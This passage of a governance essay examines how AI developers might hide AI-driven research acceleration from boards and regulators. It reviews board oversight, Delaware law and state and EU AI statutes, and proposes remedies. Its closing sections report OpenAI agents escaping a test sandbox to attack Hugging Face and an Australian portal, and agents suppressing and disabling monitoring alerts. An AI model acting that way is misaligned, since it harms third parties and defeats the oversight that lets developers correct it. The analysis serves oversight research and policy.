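A company's decision to pause an agent is weaker evidence about whether it would conceal acceleration. A developer has selfish reasons to stop using an agent that might damage its systems or embarrass it, whereas undisclosed acceleration may only benefit the company. A company can also pause an agent without telling anyone how fast its research had been going. OpenAI could have excellent rules about when to switch off a model and still understate how much the model had contributed.

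### Making a policy harder to bend

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, and restoring that requirement would be an improvement. Under the current version, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is. The difference is large when evidence is poor. If honest estimates of acceleration run from 1.3 to 3, a company cannot show that the true figure is below 2, so the older approach would require safeguards. Under the current one, the company can say that it has not yet determined whether the threshold is met. The drawback of the older approach is false alarms, which would sometimes make a company pay for protection it did not need.

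A fixed metric would leave less room for choosing a convenient definition. The company could still correct a bad definition, but it would report results under both the old and new wording for a year after each change. If the July revision made no difference to the August conclusion, Anthropic could have shown this in a paragraph.

Dated logs would help an outsider find out when management learned something. Anthropic already plans to keep extensive logs, and the record of what its agents did would show which research tasks they took over and when. To expose later editing, the company could regularly give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The outside body would not see any secrets, but if it later received the logs, it could check that they matched the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal work that the company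 never logged.

The largest change would be to let an outsider declare the threshold met. Reviewers can already disagree with Anthropic in public, though sometimes only if Anthropic chooses not to block them. Anthropic could have vetoed a review of its misalignment risks by METR staff, or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it did neither, and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. But a reviewer's disagreement does not trigger any safeguards, whereas an outside declaration would, unless the company could persuade the reviewer that the finding was wrong.

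Anthropic's policy requires outside review only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. If management wrongly concludes that none has, it avoids the review most likely to expose the mistake. Anthropic invited METR in without waiting to reach that conclusion, but another management might not. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review at any time. But the trustees would need to suspect a problem to use that power well, and the policy makes Anthropic responsible for briefing them.

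## What a board can learn when management controls the information

A frontier developer's directors depend on briefings, much as Anthropic's trustees do. They can dismiss the chief executive, which no outside assessor can, but most of them work part-time and see little of the research. Schuett (2023) calls this a principal-agent problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but executives know the facts and may tell directors only what they think the directors want to hear.

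### How a figure reaches the boardroom

Suppose a research team compares this year's training methods with last year's and estimates that AI has sped up the company's research by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, with a best guess of 1.9. The head of research summarizes this in two pages for the chief executive. The chief executive's office then writes one line for the next board meeting, saying that AI is speeding up research significantly but has not doubled the pace. The item gets ten minutes. Management has dropped the range, chosen the wording and limited the discussion, all without anyone lying. If the minutes record only "an update on research productivity", nobody can later work out what the directors heard.

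A board committee has more time than the full board, but the same executives usually write its papers. Outside advisers can ask harder questions, though management often hires them and decides what they see. Internal auditors are employees who check how the company manages its risks and report to the board, so they can examine the evidence behind the papers unless management steers them away from it. Direct contact with staff is the least filtered source but also the least reliable, since it depends on who happens to meet a director and is willing to talk.

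Some information never reaches management. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who implement a safety framework know more about it than senior executives do, and that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to their superiors.

Management's control of information is a bigger problem for acceleration than for finances, because acceleration has no standard accounts. A director with no technical training can read financial accounts, compare them with last year's and rely on an auditor's signature. But to understand why the same evidence supports acceleration figures of both 1.1 and 2.9, that director needs an expert's help, and the most accessible experts work for the executives who chose the figure.

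Rapid AI progress makes it harder for a board to stay informed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual reviews. It also gives an example of how quickly a briefing can go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A director who relied on the August papers in November would have asked about the wrong problem. Fast progress also gives management more control over timing, because managers who get a striking result the week after a board meeting can wait until the next one to report it.

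### Why a stricter board may hear less

Appointing tougher directors can leave a board less informed. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) explains why. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he reveals what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also monitors him more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he has more reason to keep things from it. Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

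In a hypothetical case, a chief executive knows that research has sped up sharply. He thinks the board's advice would be worth $30 million to the company, but the board might impose safeguards that cost $100 million. He will tell the board only if he thinks the chance of that is below 30%. He therefore tells a lenient board that has a 20% chance of imposing safeguards, but not a strict board that would have a 50% chance if it knew, so the strict board never imposes them.

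The result changes if the board might find out anyway. Let *A* be the value of the advice, *C* the cost of the safeguards, *m* the chance that an informed board imposes them, and *q* the chance that the board learns the truth from someone else. A chief executive who keeps quiet loses the advice and still faces an expected cost of *q* × *m* × *C*. He does better to speak when

A > (1 − q) × m × C

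| Chance the board finds out by itself | Strictest board he would still tell (chance that it imposes safeguards) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% |

In this example, a board with its own sources can be strict and still hear from the chief executive. A penalty for concealment would give him more reason to speak. If the board becomes stricter without improving its sources, it may know less than before.

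The theory covers only what is best for shareholders, who do not bear all the harm if a dangerous model escapes control. It also assumes that the chief executive wants advice. A founder who thinks part-time directors have little to teach him about AI research would set *A* close to zero, and then even a friendly board would learn almost nothing from him. The theory also limits the chief executive to speaking or keeping quiet, but he can tell the board a flattering part of the truth.

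Later theory complicates the case for friendly boards. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) finds in a model that a somewhat friendly board is best when the chief executive knows much more than the directors and they cannot commit in advance to how they will treat him. If they can commit, a somewhat antagonistic board is better. A developer's board might commit itself by deciding beforehand which safeguards each reported figure will trigger, so that the chief executive knows the consequences of an honest report. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* adds that powerful chief executives who pick their own directors may want more monitoring than shareholders would choose. Outsiders should therefore not take a board of apparently strict monitors as proof that management was overruled on its membership.

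### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. According to Toner, Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and the directors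 lost trust in him only after years of such incidents.

Keach Hagey reported a more specific case in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that after a long board meeting, an employee stopped a director in a hallway and asked whether the board knew that Microsoft had tested one of the enhancements in India without approval. The executives had not mentioned the test at the meeting.

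Much of the board's other evidence also came from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that, while he was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. He had relied largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. So the directors learned what they did outside regular reporting channels, by asking for a document, meeting an employee by chance, and hearing from two senior executives who bypassed Altman.

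Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the affair and concluded that the dismissal did not result from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. In The Economist, Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. They also replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

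Both sides have reasons to defend what they did, and OpenAI published only a summary of the WilmerHale review. Schuett advises treating reports of the dispute with caution and says it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything. But even if Taylor's answer about ChatGPT is entirely fair, management thought the launch too minor to mention, and some directors thought they should have known. A chief executive could make the same judgment about a model used only inside the company, and the directors would not find out about it from Twitter because there would be no public launch.

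### The duty to keep a reporting system

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to oversee the business. Shareholders who sue directors for failing in this duty bring what lawyers call a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. They can succeed by showing that the directors never set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that the directors must have acted in bad faith, for example by knowing that they were not doing their jobs, so it is not enough to show that the system worked badly.

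In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* let a shareholder's claim of failed oversight go forward against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Management had test results showing the bacteria in the company's plants, but the directors did not know. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for handling the issue. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* recounts that a lower court had dismissed the case because it thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well the company's controls worked, not whether they existed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable board-level oversight system and cannot simply rely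 on whatever management chooses to report.

Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 Max airliner killed 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law to win on, but let most of the case against the directors proceed. She found that the complaint sufficiently suggested that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs after it, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). She also held that if the records Boeing handed over contained no evidence in the directors' favor, it was reasonable to infer that no such evidence existed. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed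 to add a director with safety experience.

Both rulings came before any trial, and neither court decided whether the directors had done what the shareholders alleged. A developer whose board never discussed internal deployment would still be taking a real legal risk, especially if AI models were almost its only product, as ice cream was for Blue Bell.

The duty gives much less protection against misleading briefings. The same developer might set up a safety committee that meets every quarter, receives a two-page paper on acceleration and asks sensible questions, which the minutes record. Even if management understates the figure every time, the directors have tried to set up a system and have not knowingly ignored a warning. Delaware's corporate statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so their defense is stronger when management misleads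 them more convincingly.

Boeing's directors had less of an excuse after the first crash, because everyone knew that a new airliner had crashed. The pace of research can double without any such public warning. Shareholders may also have no loss to sue over if concealment makes the company richer, as with securities law.

Shareholders could instead sue the executives who misled the board, since officers also owe duties to the company. But they would first have to discover the deception. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, mostly limiting it to formal documents such as minutes and papers for the board. In this example, management used those same documents to mislead the directors.

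### What today's committees and trustees can demand

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, Altman left and the company reorganized the committee under an independent chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release.

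OpenAI strengthened these powers in October 2025 to get the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its new corporate structure. The committee stayed with the nonprofit parent and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit the release. Its chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can attend its board meetings and receive the information its directors get. This access is useful, but management prepares the papers he sees, as it does for the directors.

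The clearest power of OpenAI's committee is to halt a release, but the company could use a model internally for months to speed up its research without releasing it. The committee oversees safety practices more broadly, so it can ask about internal models, but someone has to tell it which models exist. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also calls for a board committee, which could have the same weakness.

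Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company, can choose most of the directors but has less power over information. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees were entitled to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A doubling in the pace of research might matter more than any of those actions, but it happens gradually and nobody has to sign off on it. The trustees' best way to learn more than management tells them may be to choose directors who will insist on seeing the evidence, because directors have a stronger legal right to it.

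A Delaware director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and can go to court if management refuses. A trustee or a member of an outside advisory board has no such right unless the company grants it.

### Four ways to give directors better information

The proposed remedies differ in who appoints the people involved, who pays for them and who can refuse their requests.

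| Remedy | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment oversight board | The company, or a government for models that affect national security | Probably the company | Management, unless the board's founding document guarantees access |
| Internal audit team | The directors appoint its head | The company, from a budget the directors approve | In principle nobody, though managers can delay or steer the work |
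| Separate budget and technical staff | The directors | The company, in an amount the directors set | Management can refuse the staff, but a director can go to court |
| Direct access to logs | The directors choose who reads them | The company | Whoever runs the logging system |

The oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose could review internal AI use every day, with dashboards showing unusual patterns. This would give it far more information than a quarterly paper. But a separate document would specify what the board may see, and if the company writes that document, management can limit the board's access. A board of government officials would be harder to dismiss, though it would still start from a report by the company's employees.

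Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The chief risk officer would tell directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment. Auditors could interview staff, read internal documents and attend the meetings where researchers discuss test results. They could also check whether the acceleration figure in the board's papers matches the one executives use for planning. A mismatch would be easy to explain to a director who knows nothing about machine learning.

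At the time, Schuett saw no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team. That may change if developers list on the New York Stock Exchange, which requires internal audit, but Nasdaq does not require it. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the gravest risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets each company decide who does this work.

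Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people understand both auditing and AI, and if a company recruits auditors from its own research teams, they may end up checking work they helped design. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. The most sensitive material could then stay with the head of audit, which reduces the risk of leaks but makes the specialists depend on one employee's account of it.

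An audit can also examine the wrong thing. Reviews of committees and decision rights are cheap and stay valid for a long time, but they may miss what is happening in the underlying systems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known flaws in its software. An auditor could confirm that a developer's safety committee meets on time and receives its papers without checking whether those papers are accurate. A rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks, can finish before the next major model arrives but gives only limited assurance.

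A separate budget would let directors hire their own experts without asking the chief executive. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already lets a listed company's audit committee hire advisers, and requires the company to pay them what the committee decides is appropriate. A company could give its safety committee the same power through its own rules. When OpenAI first announced its safety committee, it said the company would retain outside experts to support the committee's work.

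A frontier developer could easily afford three or four machine learning engineers who work only for the directors. They could repeat an estimate with the unreleased models included, or ask why the company had changed its baseline. Keeping them independent would be harder, because they would probably own shares, have friends on the research teams and hope to return to research later. The directors could pay them in cash rather than shares, appoint them for a fixed term and require board approval for any later job at the company.

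Even with direct access to the logs, no director can read a billion agent decisions a month, so someone has to write queries. If that person reports to management, the director is still relying on management's summary. The logs would not give directors an acceleration figure, but they could answer a few factual questions. The directors' engineers could find out which models staff used last month, when each became available, and how many agents were running experiments, then compare the answers with the board's papers. Finding a model that was missing from the papers would be serious, whatever its effect on acceleration.

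I would put the audit team and the directors' own engineers first because they make each other more useful. The engineers can tell whether a figure is reasonable, and the auditors can find out whether management believes it.

### When directors share the gain

All four remedies work only if directors would act on the truth once they had it. But directors often own shares or options, and a founder may have chosen them. If concealment preserves a lead worth billions, a fully informed board might approve of it. Its members could sincerely believe they were protecting shareholders or keeping dangerous knowledge from careless rivals.

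A nonprofit parent does not remove this interest. After the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit held about 26% of the for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit's directors do not personally receive that money, but the nonprofit can do much more of what it considers good if the company stays ahead.

Directors may also prefer not to know about serious dangers, because the Caremark rule requires a board to respond to any it learns of. A board with a respectable committee and no bad news is fairly safe from a lawsuit, so a cautious director might support regular briefings but never ask for the range behind the estimate.

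Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, and they can replace directors who go along with concealment. But they would first have to learn that the board knew about it, most likely from a dissenting director or an employee.

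## Reports to governments and whether they can be checked

Governments own no shares in the developers and can require them to report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI since 2024, and several of these cover internal deployment. But the laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without telling any official how fast its research is going.

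### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may set "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

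Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Acceleration is not on this list. It may make such an incident happen sooner, but the company has to mention it only if its own risk assessment covers it.

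Suppose a developer's models have tripled the pace of its research. The developer might state in its quarterly summary that staff use the models for programming and experiments, that a monitoring system covers this use, and that the company judges the catastrophic risk to be low. A developer whose models have sped up its research by only 10% could send the same three statements. Both summaries could be true, and the official who reads them could not tell which company's research had sped up more.

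SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban on misleading statements about the framework could apply to acceleration indirectly. If a company's framework contains an acceleration threshold, and the company claims to be below it when management believes otherwise, the company has probably broken the law. But the company writes the framework, and can leave such a threshold out or keep it in a separate voluntary policy. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. When honest estimates of acceleration range from 1.3 to 3, a low one may well be exempt.

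The statute requires much less of the state in handling the summaries. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send it, but it need not review the internal-use summaries. It must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. The public cannot get them through a records request. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but a misleading summary might never reach anyone who knows enough to doubt it.

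People who have studied SB 53 disagree about whether it includes any verification. Brookings published a favorable reading that describes framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law lacks verification.

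The law's text supports the critics' view, since it gives no official the right to inspect a model, audit a company or demand the assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can sue over a violation, and a court could then order the company to produce documents. A company that redacts a document it must publish also has to keep the full version for five years. Some evidence would therefore survive, but the attorney general would first need grounds to suspect that something was wrong.

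### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties as SB 53, according to Kwon and Casper. It also requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but not the data behind them, and it provides no independent way to check them. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to watch, but it does not list the models those companies use internally. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer could try to keep a sensitive project out of the state.

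Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. The audits begin in 2028. Between November 2026 and then, a developer with an acceleration of 2 would make progress that would have taken more than two years at the old pace. An auditor could catch a false account of a company's safeguards, but might not examine acceleration.

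The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", a phrase Kwon and Casper interpret to include internal deployment within the EU. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Nobody has tested these boundaries in court. A company that used its newest model only in its American offices could argue that the Act did not yet apply to that model.

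Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, a developer must give regulators a detailed report on each of its most powerful models when it places the model on the market. The report must describe how the developer uses the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). This is the closest any rule in force comes to requiring developers to report acceleration, but it covers what the model does in research and not how much faster the research goes. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

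The EU's AI Act grants stronger investigative powers than American states' AI laws do. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission request documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model.

| Law or bill | What officials receive about internal use | Power to inspect or demand records |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally quarterly, and incident reports | None in the statute |
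| New York, RAISE Act | Similar summaries, faster incident reports and a register of developers | No independent check on the summaries |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A description of safety processes, incident reports and, once a model counts as on the market, a detailed report | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Code, training data and model weights, on request | Yes, if officials know whom to ask |
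| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Incident reports within 15 days | Emergency orders to preserve evidence |

### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). With all three, the department could assess a model itself instead of relying on the developer's summary.

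However, the bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer that kept its model internal could refuse to cooperate for years without triggering the ban. Such a developer most needs checking, because it expects to gain more from the research a model does than from selling it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, responds to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. I describe the attack below. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could also order a company to preserve model weights and the automatic records of what the system did. Those records could show how much research the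 agents were doing. But the department could issue the order only after an incident, and the bill covers companies that make the technology available to third parties, so I doubt it would apply to a purely internal model.

In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "statement of principles", under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also calls for an external auditor. An auditor could be useful, but breaking a voluntary promise is not an offense and gives no agency the right to see a company's records. The accord might still help because, if a company publicly says it has kept the accord,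 investors or a state attorney general could later challenge that statement as misleading.

### Gaps in scope, timing and information

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three kinds of gap. One is in scope, because California and New York both expect companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. "Extensively" could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. A developer might call six months of heavy use an experiment and put off the review.

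Lawmakers could define the trigger by what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. Kwon and Casper think this would target the right systems but would depend on reports that regulators cannot easily verify. Alternatively, they suggest, the duties could begin once the total computing power a company has used to run a model passes a set limit. An agency could check that more easily, but heavy use of computing power does not always mean high risk.

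The second problem is timing, since an internal model can change every week without a release. The company decides which changes are large enough to report between its regular summaries. If the company sets the threshold at a 5% improvement on some measure, and its engineers improve the model by 3% a week, no single change reaches the threshold, but after 12 weeks the model is about 43% better on that measure (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43).

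At an acceleration of 2, even a quarterly report covers six months of progress at the earlier rate. The agency may be further behind than that, because the company needs time to write the report. If *a* is the acceleration, *T* the months between reports and *d* the months spent writing each one, the longest delay, measured in progress at the old pace, is

a × (T + d)

If quarterly reports take a month to write, an agency's information can be up to four months old. In that time, a company does as much research as it would have done in 8 months at the earlier pace if the acceleration is 2, or in 12 months if it is 3. If the company chose a six-month schedule and persuaded the state that it was reasonable, those figures would rise to 14 and 21 months. For each report to cover as much research as a quarterly report did before AI sped up the work, the agency would need one every six weeks at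 an acceleration of 2 and every month at 3.

The third gap is information, since officials cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. A regulator with both New York's register and the EU's power to request documents would know which company to ask and could compel an answer, but it would still have to guess which model to ask about. Kwon and Casper suggest adding the underlying test data to the quarterly reports, having companies keep continuous records that an outsider can audit, and giving regulators periodic access to inspect them. They acknowledge this would require secure facilities and technically skilled officials, and cite banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as industries where governments have managed it.

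### A more informative report

Charnock and colleagues have written the most specific proposal for what these reports should contain. The reports would cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems used to build models, even if customers can use the same model. This closes a loophole in definitions that cover only models exclusive to the company, under which a developer could stop reporting on a model by releasing it to a few customers.

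Their list has four parts:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to them.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
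- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behavior.

Companies would report whenever their internal use of AI changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive parts. Charnock and colleagues also cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) to base each report's depth on how much capability or risk has grown since the last one, so that companies wouldn't have to repeat themselves when little has changed.

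Several of these items would help an agency estimate acceleration. If agents now work alone for three days instead of an hour, and use half of the company's computing power instead of a tenth, the research has probably changed in an important way. If the company reported no change while its public models suddenly improved, the report would look odd.

But Charnock and colleagues name four disclosures to prioritize because they burden companies least: the behaviors a company monitors and its planned responses, how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, the safety measures, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. This shorter list drops the figures on computing power and unsupervised work. A law based on it would improve what governments know about safety but tell them little more about the speed of AI development. A better list for tracking speed would keep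 those two figures and add the acceleration estimate, with its range, that management uses in planning.

Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check its report, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written report could embarrass them later. This is too optimistic for reports about acceleration. A written report deters a company from misleading only if someone is likely to learn the truth and compare it with the report, and the chance of that may be small when summaries are confidential and there are no inspections. Developers also have more incentive to mislead when concealment protects a larger lead.

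They also warn that a company facing more disclosure may examine itself less closely to avoid having bad news to report. SB 53 asks for a summary of "any assessment", so a superficial assessment yields a reassuring summary. Requiring specific measurements would make this harder.

### The first year of SB 53 reports

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a developer on the standard schedule should have sent at least three summaries by November. Companies can submit them, along with incident reports, through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are confidential, so the public does not know whether any developer has mentioned acceleration in them.

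The annual reports that Cal OES will start publishing in 2027 will reveal little more. They will contain anonymous, combined information about critical safety incidents, but the law does not require them to cover the internal-use summaries, or even to give the number of companies that sent one.

In the best-known dispute of the law's first months, reported by Nolan (2026) in February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The group could make this accusation because it could compare a public model with a published framework. Outsiders can't make that comparison when the company never releases the model and the state never publishes the summary.

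The Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, which should help the office understand what it receives. Others who worked on it have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing for experts with the companies it oversees.

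### OpenAI's incidents as a test of reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when a large group of its agents escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

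By these dates, OpenAI made a public disclosure within a day of identifying its agents, well within California's 15-day limit and also within New York's 72-hour limit. But the date of discovery is open to argument. According to HotHardware, OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity before the two companies exchanged information. A deadline that runs from "discovery" could start when an engineer sees something strange or when management accepts what it means, and a company that prefers the later date can investigate slowly.

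More seriously, SB 53 apparently required no report at all. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake, Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

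OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company may have been sincere, but it also had an interest in looking cooperative after the attack.

A less famous disclosure fits the law's deception category better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. OpenAI would have had to tell Cal OES within 15 days if the incident involved deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk, but the company is the first to judge whether it met those conditions. Any report it filed is confidential.

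California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about its precautions. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the case relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, both much older than SB 53. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

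One of them concerns an earlier breach. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that the complaint describes an OpenAI agent hacking into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack. The date OpenAI learned of this breach is important. If the company knew before July 11, it had a warning that its agents could get out and attack someone. If it found the breach only when it searched its old records after July, the case points to poor monitoring and is weak evidence of concealment.

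The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company then obstructed its inquiry. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI's response to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman said the company had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also said the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major developer has identified.

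Even if every allegation is true, these events were easier for outsiders to detect than acceleration would be. Hugging Face noticed the attack because its own servers were the target, whereas faster research has no similar victim to report it. The figure of 80 is more relevant to internal deployment because the state says OpenAI itself provided it during an investigation. The attorney general had opened that investigation because of an attack that was already public.

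The lawsuit may reveal information that SB 53 cannot. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, expects that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that put "rapid model development" ahead of safety, so documents about the speed of OpenAI's research could be relevant. But Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence from the public.

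### When a government would rather not know

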